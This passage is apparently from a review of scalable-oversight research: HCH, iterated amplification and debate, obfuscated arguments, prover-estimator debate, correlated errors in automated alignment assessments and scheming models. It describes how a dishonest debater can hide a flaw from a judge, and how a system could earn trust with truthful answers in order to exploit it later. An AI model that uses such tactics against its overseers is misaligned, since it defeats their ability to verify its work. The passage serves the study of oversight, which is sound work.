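Wentworth calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He says most people in real bureaucracies are decent and trying to help, but the results are still poor because good coordination is scarce. Good interfaces, the points where two parts of a job exchange information, are also scarce. Businesses would pay a great deal for a general solution to either problem, but none is on the market.

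He doesn't deny that some problems split well. Assembly lines divide manufacturing into separate steps, and competitive markets divide production among firms that know little about one another. But he argues that an alignment strategy needs splitting to work almost everywhere. People would have to split every subproblem of alignment, then every subproblem of those, and the whole plan could fail if they couldn't split just one without missing something important. If a plan had 500 essential subproblems and people had a 99% chance of splitting each one, independently of the others, their chance of splitting them all would be under 1%.

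That conclusion is too strong, because whether a problem can be split depends on how large the pieces may be. Someone with a week may be able to solve a subproblem that nobody can divide into fifteen-minute pieces, and a designer could allow a week for some subproblems. But the strategy then loses part of its appeal, because the pieces were meant to be small enough for people to demonstrate and check.

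The comparison with companies also needs care, because a hundred people can match anything one person does in a month by letting one of them do it while the others wait. Wentworth says the strategy requires the group to succeed without any member doing a large share of the thinking. For example, he expects a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law to write a worse contract together than one person who knew both. He expects the same problem in experiments that pair a non-expert with a knowledgeable AI model.

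Wentworth also relied on a participant's account of the relay, in which each player had about five minutes, though he was unsure of the figure. The notes were mostly useless, people kept repeating each other's work, and eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in five minutes. Wentworth thought this basically matched the official account. Both accounts say that relays mostly went badly, but the organisers gave players ten minutes, reported only four solutions and did not mention a lone solver. They also described a problem on which progress was clearly cumulative. The participant may have seen different chains, but the story is weak evidence about any others.

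One critic of Wentworth's argument replied that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, sale value rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and that nearly every one that sold for over $100 million had more than a hundred. Wentworth answered that success leads to hiring, not the other way round, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. A hundred people would then produce only as much as ten people working separately, but that would be enough for iterated amplification, which needs only that a team do somewhat better than an individual.

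But companies may do this well only because their staff don't work in isolation. One engineer who had served on many design teams agreed that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them. But in the engineer's experience, the ten constantly explain things to each other, until each understands much of what the others know. They have to, because any simplified description of a component leaves out details that turn out to matter elsewhere. The best fix for a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a programmable chip may disappear once somebody realises that the team slightly misunderstood the customer's requirements. Someone who knows only about lasers or only about chips will miss both solutions. The engineer expected a project to collapse if a manager replaced the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

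This objection is more specific than a general complaint about bureaucracy, and harder to answer. A tree works well when the parts of a problem barely affect one another. Somebody choosing where to live could send a copy of themselves to every neighbourhood in every city, have each one report on safety, price and so on, and compare the reports. The laser problem is different because the right question ("could we change the algorithm?") lies outside the part that went wrong.

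Wentworth returned to the subject in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, which retells a conversation about how large groups accomplish big things. One speaker suggests dividing a project so that teams need to consult each other only about a few matters, such as how to share building space. The other replies that this sounds great if you already have a good way to divide it. Wentworth puts the exchange under the motto "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". Whether a problem can be divided cleanly depends on the problem itself, however the organisation working on it is structured.

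### Would copies of one person coordinate better?

The workers in HCH are copies of a single person, so the failures of human organisations may not apply to it. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, made this argument using economics. The theory of the firm explains why companies and markets waste effort, and its models nearly always assume that people have different goals. In these models, workers exaggerate their own contribution, and buyers and sellers misstate what a deal is worth to them. If everyone shared the same goal, most of this waste would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. Dai was sceptical of HCH on other grounds but thought Wentworth was far too confident.

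Wentworth had read the same literature, but he thinks coordination is hard in large part because people lack information, such as which piece of work caused a success or how much effort a request will take from a colleague. He had worked at start-ups where about twenty people wanted basically the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

Another participant in the discussion supported him with a story from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates trusted one another, but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. The arguments largely stopped once they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they estimated the risk and paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. Dai accepted that it takes work to find out how much an action harms someone else, but said an HCH tree has unlimited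 free labour to do that work.

The story supports Wentworth's claim that shared goals aren't enough. But it also shows that one good rule can remove much of the problem for a group with shared goals, which supports the other side of the argument.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who sided with the proponents, emphasised such rules. In a human organisation, it takes effort to teach each new employee a sophisticated way of working. In a tree built from one AI model, designers develop the protocol once and every copy can use it, so the same budget can produce a far better protocol. Shah also expected the copies to be less political than people, since they would be identical and trained to do the task at hand. A hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2<sup>100</sup> agents, which could use strategies that no human institution has been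 large enough to try.

The relay's failure had not surprised Shah either. Before anyone had played, he predicted that a relay would take more than fifty times as long as he would alone to solve one hard problem, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people. He considered a 45-minute problem much more feasible, though he thought the fifth player might well ignore the notes and simply solve it. Wentworth later heard that something close to this had happened. Because both sides expected the relay to go badly, its failure does little to settle their disagreement. Shah said in 2022 that he would have been significantly more hopeful with thirty minutes per person, but could find no record of saying so at the time.

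Wentworth conceded only the point about protocols. He said that if this was the main reason to expect HCH to outperform real institutions, researchers should put it at the centre of their proposals and test it on people straight away. He asked why simulated humans would behave better than real ones, given that most of these schemes train models to imitate people. Shah replied that he had in mind a model that pursues its task about as competently as a person but lacks a person's other desires. In his view, training such a model is the hard part, and is separate from the question of bureaucracy.

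As for scale, Wentworth observed that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow. One could always claim that things change completely at some enormous size, but one could say that about anything. Shah agreed that size helps only if a small team of fifteen-minute workers at least slightly outperforms one of them, a medium-sized team outperforms a small one, and so on. The 2<sup>100</sup> agents thus add nothing to the case unless the earlier steps work. (Wentworth also feared that persuasive falsehoods would spread up the tree, which is a danger to safety as much as to competence.)

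Both men also imagined an organisation made up of copies of themselves. Shah thought that a group of Shahs would do much better than one, once they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth agreed that a small team of Wentworths would greatly outperform him, but he expected a larger number of them to refuse to work as a bureaucracy. Instead, he thought, they would form small teams that met in person, discuss their findings on forums, and offer rewards for solving problems. He was fairly optimistic about that arrangement. However, the units would no longer be isolated from each other, so there would be no guarantee that each one does a single small job that somebody can inspect.

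### The Ramanujan question

Some people seem to solve problems without any steps that another person could follow. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and later mathematicians have proved almost all of them correct. He credited his family goddess with his ability. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asked whether a tree of people who reason in words could match an AI that worked the way Ramanujan did. To "epistemically dominate" a system means, roughly, to know everything it knows. An overseer who doesn't can't be sure of noticing what the system is doing. Zhu accepted that step-by-step reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results but saw no reason to think it could have produced them.

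In one anecdote from the essay, Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Which house is it, and how many houses are there? Ramanujan replied at once with a continued fraction that solved the problem for streets of every length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, and then asked himself which one.

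Call the house *h*. The numbers to its left add up to *h*(*h* − 1)/2 and those to its right to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *h*(*h* + 1)/2. These are equal when

*h*<sup>2</sup> = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

A tree of ordinary people could finish from here by brute force, with somebody checking whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a perfect square for each of the 451 possible street lengths. Only *n* = 288 works, with *h* = 204. Each check is self-contained and requires no insight. But this method solves the problem only for this street, whereas Ramanujan's answer covered all such streets.

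The general solution comes from rewriting the equation. If *p* = 2*n* + 1 and *q* = 2*h*, it becomes

*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*q*<sup>2</sup> = 1,

which mathematicians know as Pell's equation. Its solutions come from the continued fraction for the square root of 2:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting this off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on for ever. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, and the next solution, 577/408, gives *n* = 288 and *h* = 204.

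A comment published with *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses this derivation to argue that the flashes of insight are exaggerated. An experienced mathematician could plausibly reduce the problem to Pell's equation within a minute, and the link from there to continued fractions is standard. Ramanujan had worked with continued fractions for much of his life. The comment also cites the mathematician Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and became convinced that Ramanujan had worked out each one step by step. Ramanujan's famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in more than one way also came from earlier work, since he had written it in a notebook years before.

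So Ramanujan's thinking was probably less mysterious than the legend suggests, which removes the most exotic version of the problem. But the comment attributes his speed to the hundreds or thousands of hours a mathematician spends in one area, and a copy in HCH never gets those hours. A tree of copies of an average analyst would have to use written messages to reconstruct the expertise that copies of Ramanujan would start with.

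Another reply to Zhu considers how the tree might do that by taking the AI theorem-prover apart, working out why its methods succeed, and then reasoning in the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could match another system using a modest multiple of that system's resources. Reverse engineering could take far more, because the tree might first have to decipher an opaque algorithm and then develop new mathematics to explain it.

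But the tree may not need to understand an intuition to use it. It can check how often the theorem-prover's past conjectures turned out to be true and trust new ones accordingly, as people do with a colleague who has good hunches. This is sound as long as the tree has no reason to suspect that the prover is reliable only on claims the tree can check. A system that told the truth to earn trust it planned to exploit later would pass the same test.

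### Understanding a problem before splitting it

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, argues that the difficulty of splitting problems lies in ordinary thinking rather than in genius. People already solve problems by splitting them. To work out 12 × 17 in their heads, most people do 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, and add the results. With harder problems, Harth argues, they alternate between asking a question and answering it, and each answer changes what they ask next. They work out the full decomposition only as they come to understand the problem, and doing so may be most of the work. For instance, someone proving that there are infinitely many primes may think of the key subquestion only after looking for a contradiction for a while.

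Harth compares a person who has an hour at the top of an HCH tree with a person who thinks alone for a hundred years. The one in the tree gets excellent answers but can ask only a limited number of questions. Suppose each answer increases a person's progress by a fraction *c* of what they have already achieved, because understanding more leads to better questions. Starting from 1, progress after *t* questions is

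*f*(*t*) = (1 + *c*)<sup>*t*</sup>.

In an example with invented numbers, the person in the tree gains 50% from each answer and has time for twenty questions, which compounds to about 3,300 times the starting point. The solitary thinker gains a thousandth as much per question, or 0.05%, and passes the same point after roughly 16,000 questions. At five seconds each, these take less than a day of the thinker's century.

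This model is rough, as Harth says, and real progress comes in jumps, but it explains why good answers to subquestions may not be enough. Harth doubts that it would help much for the person in the tree to delegate the difficulty by asking "What is the best way to think about this problem?" If good questions come from alternating between asking and solving, the copies who receive that request must make almost as much progress as if they were solving the original problem. When people get stuck, they usually lack a new angle, which is hard to get by asking someone else for one.

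More is lost when people pass on their results in written messages. The people in a subtree may do a thousand hours of work, but the person who asked the question reads only their conclusion and doesn't acquire the skill that produced it. A side remark may also be worth more than the answer but never reach anyone who would recognise its value. Harth mentions that one of the central ideas of the essays probably began as a footnote. In a stronger version of HCH, people can go back to the same copy with further questions and point others to it. Harth thinks this would help with missing context but not with the other problems.

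Based on this argument, Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would not manage anything equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook using people who were new to the subject and had at most thirty minutes each. Before writing the series of essays, Harth would have said 50 to 60%.

Harth was far more hopeful about debate, where the debaters supply the decomposition, and gave it about an 80% chance of avoiding fundamental problems of this kind. In one of the essays, Harth divides the short proof of a linear algebra exercise into seven claims. If the opponent disputes only the third, that λ<sup>2</sup> + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)<sup>2</sup> + ¾, a judge who has never studied linear algebra needs only school algebra to check it.

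Iterated amplification can meet some of these objections. Its model, X, keeps what it learns between rounds, so over millions of examples it can build up the kind of skill that a fresh copy of a person can't acquire in fifteen minutes. But a human, or a model that imitates one, still chooses the subquestions. Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate questioner to expose inconsistencies in the answers, so that human ingenuity would no longer limit the choice of subquestions. The human overseer would then no longer decide how to split each question, though, and those decisions were supposed to be one way the system learned what people want.

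## Can the partial answers be combined without large errors?

Even when a problem is split well, some of the partial answers will be wrong. How much this matters depends on how the answers fit together. One mistake can ruin an argument in which every step is necessary, while a conclusion that rests on many separate observations can still hold when several of them are wrong.

### How small errors add up

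Suppose a task has 100 necessary steps, and each comes out right 99% of the time, independently of the rest. The chance that all of them come out right is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

A system built from units that rarely fail would therefore fail at the whole task nearly two-thirds of the time. For the system to get the whole task right 99% of the time, each unit could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

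A cheap remedy is to give each step to three units and keep the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003.

With voting, each step is correct 99.97% of the time and all 100 steps are correct about 97% of the time, for three times the work. Voting is this effective here because two units rarely get the same step wrong. It later helped a system of AI agents complete a puzzle of more than a million moves.

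Copies of one model may well make mistakes on the same steps. In the table below, each unit still makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but on some of those steps all three units are wrong at once.

| Share of a unit's mistakes common to all three | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

Adding more voters does not help much. If half of the mistakes are shared by every voter, even a thousand voters per step can't raise the overall success rate above 61%, because in those cases they all vote for the same wrong answer.

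*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports results that fit this pattern. Panels of AI judges were no more accurate overall than single judges, and when every judge on a panel was the same model, wrong positions persuaded them at least as well as right ones. Panels of people did better, especially when the more confident members' votes counted for more.

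Copies of a model don't share every mistake, though. Pfau's *Scalable oversight at Resolution* describes a debate experiment in which a judge scored a solution after reading a critique and a rebuttal. Averaging the score over many critiques and rebuttals helped a lot. Using the same effort to find the most damaging critique added little, except in one coding test. So some of a model's errors are random and averaging removes them, but designers who rely on voting need to know how many errors are not random.

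### Ten studies and one assumption

Shared mistakes can do even more harm when the partial answers are pieces of evidence. Suppose a developer commissions ten studies to find out whether a new AI system is dangerous, and each study has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion.

But suppose all ten studies assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. There is a 5% chance that this is false, and in that case every study misses the danger. Let *s* be the chance that the shared assumption is false, *m* the chance that a single study misses the danger when the assumption is true, and *n* the number of studies. Then

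P(all miss) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*<sup>*n*</sup>.

For each study to keep its overall 10% chance of missing the danger, *m* has to be about 5.3%. With ten studies, the formula gives a 5% chance that all of them miss it, which is 500 million times the earlier figure. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the second study, which lowers the chance from 10% to 5.3%. The third lowers it to 5.01%, and the other seven barely change it. A developer who started with even odds that the system was dangerous, and knew that a safe system would pass every study, should still put the probability of danger at one in 21 after ten clean results.

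In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about this kind of error in a plan that several AI researchers have proposed. AI agents would do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe, and that generation would then do the same for its successor. At each stage, somebody must combine a large body of research into one estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. That estimate can be badly overconfident even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

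Bowkis and colleagues trace the correlations between errors to three sources. The agents share weights, training data and the biases of the reward model used to train them. The human reviewers also share biases, and the research relies on common methods and concepts. These sources interact, because training agents on reviewers' approval tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers overlook. Human review is therefore not an independent check.

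Some of these connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model. Comparing the papers two at a time would miss others. Suppose three studies have four equally likely outcomes: only the first fails, only the second fails, only the third fails, or all three fail. Each study fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, while three independent studies would all fail only an eighth of the time.

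Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become unreliable at once. A reader who replied to a summary of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* recalled a similar failure in finance. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of loans using correlations between defaults that they had estimated while house prices were only rising. Each model was reasonable for that period, but the combined position was disastrous once prices fell.

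Another reader thought the risk of overconfidence was exaggerated, because people already discount work from sources they don't trust. On this view, developers would treat millions of AI-written papers as if they were a few thousand human ones, so the main harm would be lost productivity. Many careful researchers probably would behave this way, but they would also need to discount the collection as a whole for what the studies have in common. Even if the developer in the example assumed each study had a 50% chance of missing the danger, treating ten studies as independent would lead them to calculate only about a one in a thousand chance that all ten missed it.

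### Judgement does not disappear when a task is split

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to using problem factorisation for this kind of assessment. One is that iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that a person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But splitting up a safety assessment produces questions such as how relevant an experiment is when researchers ran it on a model they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer undermines every conclusion that depends on the experiment.

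Experiments with people suggest that errors can't easily be avoided by checking individual answers. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The experiments tested only simple forms of oversight, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the results are limited evidence about the field as a whole.

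Pfau, who worked on the paper with Bowkis, adds that such judgements are hard to isolate. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions about how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Ought's designers would want to move each decision into its own workspace, where somebody could check it. But checking them all would be impractical because there are so many, spread through so much routine work.

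Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting a problem can still help when the parts are hard, as long as people judge each part correctly more often than they would judge the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research. Even when it is true, better judgement of the parts helps little if the person who combines them multiplies probabilities that depend on one another as if they were independent.

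Bowkis and colleagues' other objection is that no existing protocol satisfactorily combines the results of subtasks in a safety assessment. Each subtask returns a probability, and the right way to combine ten probabilities depends on how they are related. Recombination is easy in a deductive argument, because a conclusion that follows from true premises is true. Asking an agent to pick out a few decisive papers would leave less to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

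### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate was supposed to spare people from checking every part. In the debate about the primes below 64, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's false count, so the debate reached a claim the judge could check in a few steps. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters can often prevent this by building a long argument that contains a fatal error, when neither side knows where the error is. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

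In one example, Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, which are so hard to find that encryption systems depend on the difficulty. Alice picks a number *X* and argues that the large number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, other than itself. Bob knows that one of these claims must be false, but he would have to factorise the large number to find out which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in two and makes the same argument again.

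Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge can learn that searching for factors is much harder than checking a proof that the test works. But the same trick is available for almost any subject. Say that Alice wants to defend a false statement, *F*. She picks a statement *A* that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so exactly one of Alice's two claims is false. She defends each of them in the same way, using new uncertain statements *B* and *C*:

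```
F
├── A
│   ├── if B, then A
│   └── if (if B, then A), then A
└── if A, then F
    ├── if C, then (if A, then F)
    └── if (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F)
```

Exactly one of the four statements at the bottom is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten levels, only one of 1,024 statements is false, so a judge who checks a hundred at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

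An honest debater may also need a long argument in which every step is necessary. A dishonest opponent can then reply that one of the steps is probably wrong but that it is hard to say which. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and every step that somebody checks holds up.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in debates between people about physics questions, such as how a ball on a string would move. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. In the honest arguments they mapped out, the two sides' final answers were often so close that a judge needed at least 99% confidence to pick the right one, which the researchers thought was probably too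 much to expect.

An expert can often be sure of an answer without being able to find the flaw in a bad argument against it. Someone who has solved hundreds of physics problems recognises the type of problem, but this doesn't help them search for the flaw among a thousand elementary statements written for a layperson. They may also suspect that something is wrong with the argument but be unable to explain why to a judge.

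These results remove much of the hope raised by the complexity arguments, which assumed debaters of unlimited ability. Barnes and Christiano argue that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust enough that only many mistakes could make it wrong. Debate might still let people verify arguments too large for them to follow unaided, but not arguments very large compared with the computation used in training.

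Iterated amplification has the same weakness. In a discussion of the work, Barnes explained that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. Such a decomposition may lead to a wrong conclusion while one with good questions leads to a right one. An overseer can't always tell them apart without expanding both completely, which iterated amplification is meant to avoid.

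### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. At the last level, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true.

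In each round, a scoring rule compares Bob's new probabilities with the probability he had given to the claim Alice has just split. If they are inconsistent in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points in proportion to the inconsistency, and Bob loses the same number. If she gets the direction wrong, she loses points. The stakes rise each round.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks to exploit is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and she earns almost nothing.

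Bob also needs to say how his estimates are related. If he could only give 100 independent probabilities of 99%, they would imply a 37% chance that all the subclaims were true, which would contradict his belief that Alice's claim is false. The protocol lets him give a probability to every combination of answers, so he can say that exactly one subclaim is false. This partly answers the second objection from Bowkis and colleagues, but the guarantee is practical only when Alice makes a few subclaims in each round. Ten yes-or-no subclaims already have 1,024 combinations, and the proof's bound on Bob's computation rises much faster than the number of combinations.

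The guarantee has two parts. First, an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and has a stable argument (stability is explained below). Second, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can keep her winnings close to zero, on average over many questions. This second part doesn't require stability. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

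An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims can produce only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, it is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being changed. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is whatever the majority finds. To reverse the conclusion, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If those errors are equally likely to fall on any favourable study, each has a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In an argument with 100 necessary steps, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion. If that error is equally likely to fall on any step, each has only a 1% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 100.

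By this measure, the comparison of two transit designs is stable if a long list of separate costs mostly favours one design by a wide margin. If the two totals are almost equal, one wrong estimate of a tunnel's cost can reverse the answer, and Alice may have no stable argument even if she is right.

An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

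The theorem also does not provide a working system. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists by describing a process that would construct him, but nobody can run this process because it requires the true answers at every step. In practice, Bob would have to learn his strategy through training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that scalable oversight research should centre on learning for this kind of reason: a protocol can certify the right answers in principle without guaranteeing that a model will learn to give them.

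In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of the original problem. Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. Those examples called for rescuing honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and a rule that rejects both had always been possible. Irving agreed. The protocol's usefulness therefore depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in the physics debates might have found some if they had looked harder for independent lines of evidence.

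### Sampling instead of estimating

The later paper *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of the corrected proof's six authors, presents a simpler protocol in which Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities. He either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her subclaims at random for closer examination. Subclaims that matter more to her conclusion are more likely to be picked.

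Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her. The table compares two versions of this claim with an argument in which every step is necessary.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Bob's chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support her | 17 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support her | 1 | 2% |
| All of 100 steps are correct | 1 | 1% |

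If Alice is lying in the first case, at least 17 of her 66 supporting papers must be bad, so Bob has roughly a one in four chance of picking a bad one even if he doesn't know which they are. If she must then defend that paper with a similar argument, and defend a claim from that argument in the same way, the chance that he picks a false claim at all three levels is at least (1/4)<sup>3</sup>, or one in 64. Repeating the debate 300 times would catch her with a probability of about 99%, while checking everything would mean examining 99<sup>3</sup>, or about 970,000, claims. If her argument depended on every step at each level, Bob's chance would be one in a million per debate.

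In general, if Alice's argument has *d* levels and each is ρ-stable, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one applies to each individual question and doesn't require Bob to adapt to Alice's strategy. Li and colleagues also prove a matching limit. Any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers but not the reasoning behind them, needs a number of judgements proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> to find a flaw reliably. In this setting, better rules can't make it possible to check delicate arguments with few judgements, so bad debate design doesn't fully explain the trouble Barnes and Christiano had.

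Some subjects can avoid the limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims, where every step matters, and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. They also show that a stable argument always exists when there is enough independent evidence, because one can repeat each uncertain step with fresh evidence and take the majority answer, as in the three-way vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that somebody would need good reason to believe the evidence is independent, and ask whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell.

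In the example of the ten studies of a dangerous AI system, Bob's random checks work however the false subclaims are distributed, provided that the person at the bottom recognises a false one. But if that person also believes that systems behave the same way in tests as in use, every study will look sound and Alice will win every debate. When a reader of the post asked about systematic human bias, Irving replied that it can spoil the result even without debate, when people examine every branch of the argument. Some protocols may be robust to certain kinds of systematic error, but he called the issue a big one and wanted more work on it.

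### Tests and proposed remedies

Researchers have not yet shown that any of these rules stop obfuscation in practice. Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the original work had been too small or weak in other ways to detect the problem. Barnes recommended running fewer, deeper experiments with well-trained judges, and testing whether a protocol gives the right answer very reliably instead of whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin. This seems right, because a 1% error rate per step compounds quickly over 100 steps.

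In one alternative, the AI systems work through their disagreement together, using methods borrowed from human mediation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests this approach on three sets of expert-level questions and states that most findings on debate come from experiments that denied the judge access to reference materials. That restriction is artificial, since a judge of a very capable system might have all the materials and still be unable to follow the argument.

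As of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the UK AI Security Institute's plan for debate, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among its remaining requirements.

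Bowkis and colleagues propose several ways to make progress on correlated evidence. Researchers could ask AI agents to predict sets of related events, to test directly whether the agents account for the connections. They could also test new protocols on questions that experts can answer but the participants can't. In another exercise, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would try to find them with AI help. For safety assessments themselves, engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. These diagrams help with dependencies that somebody has noticed.

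Their most unusual proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen to be as informative as possible. A second agent would read only these studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the first agent would be scored on how accurate those predictions were. People would have much less to read and fewer results to combine. But an agent that reproduced an error common to all the original papers would also score well, so someone would still have to test the condensed studies against evidence from outside the collection.

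## Can well-behaved parts produce an unsafe whole?

Even if every unit in a tree is honest and means well, the tree could still work towards something that none of the units wants. A model trained on the tree's answers could also acquire aims that the tree never had. Iterated amplification has to avoid both dangers in every round of training.

### The argument by induction

Call the starting model A<sub>0</sub>, the model after one round A<sub>1</sub>, and so on. The case for safety has the form of a mathematical induction:

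1. A<sub>0</sub> is aligned.
2. If A<sub>n</sub> is aligned, so is Amplify(A<sub>n</sub>), the team that an overseer forms with copies of A<sub>n</sub>.
3. If Amplify(A<sub>n</sub>) is aligned, so is A<sub>n+1</sub>, the model that learns to reproduce the team's answers.

If all three statements are true, every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. Nobody has to align a very powerful system from scratch, because each new model is only a little stronger than the last but still weaker than the team that oversees it.

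An aligned model may still misunderstand its operators or do the job badly, and good intentions alone may not last through many rounds. If each well-meaning assistant delegates to another, the hundredth may work from a badly distorted version of the original request. Christiano therefore wants each round to preserve corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected. A corrigible model leaves its operators in control and asks them when it is unsure what they would approve of.

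### Good intentions that don't add up

Suppose an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One copy of a model, trying to help, suggests increasing the number of views. Another copy, also trying to help but given only the request for more views, counts every view three times.

William Saunders, an alignment researcher, gave a less obvious example in which an assistant asks what action the user wants it to take. It splits this into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" A careful person could answer each question honestly, but together the answers produce an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values, which may differ from the real ones in ways that matter. Someone judging each answer alone could miss this. In the transit example, one copy might list what residents care about but forget quiet streets. A second copy might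 then find the design that scores best on that list, with trams running all night.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky generalises the objection using a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole produces fluent Chinese. Yudkowsky points out that if the room orders food from a restaurant, the person inside has no say in what it orders. An agent's good intentions apply only to what the agent understands, so if a large group understands something that none of its members do, their good intentions don't automatically apply to it.

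His test case was Hessian-free optimisation, which trains neural networks using information about curvature. He imagined agents who at first know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop working when the day ends. He suspected they could invent the method only by carrying out the steps of a much smarter program. If so, the program's aims would matter rather than the agents'.

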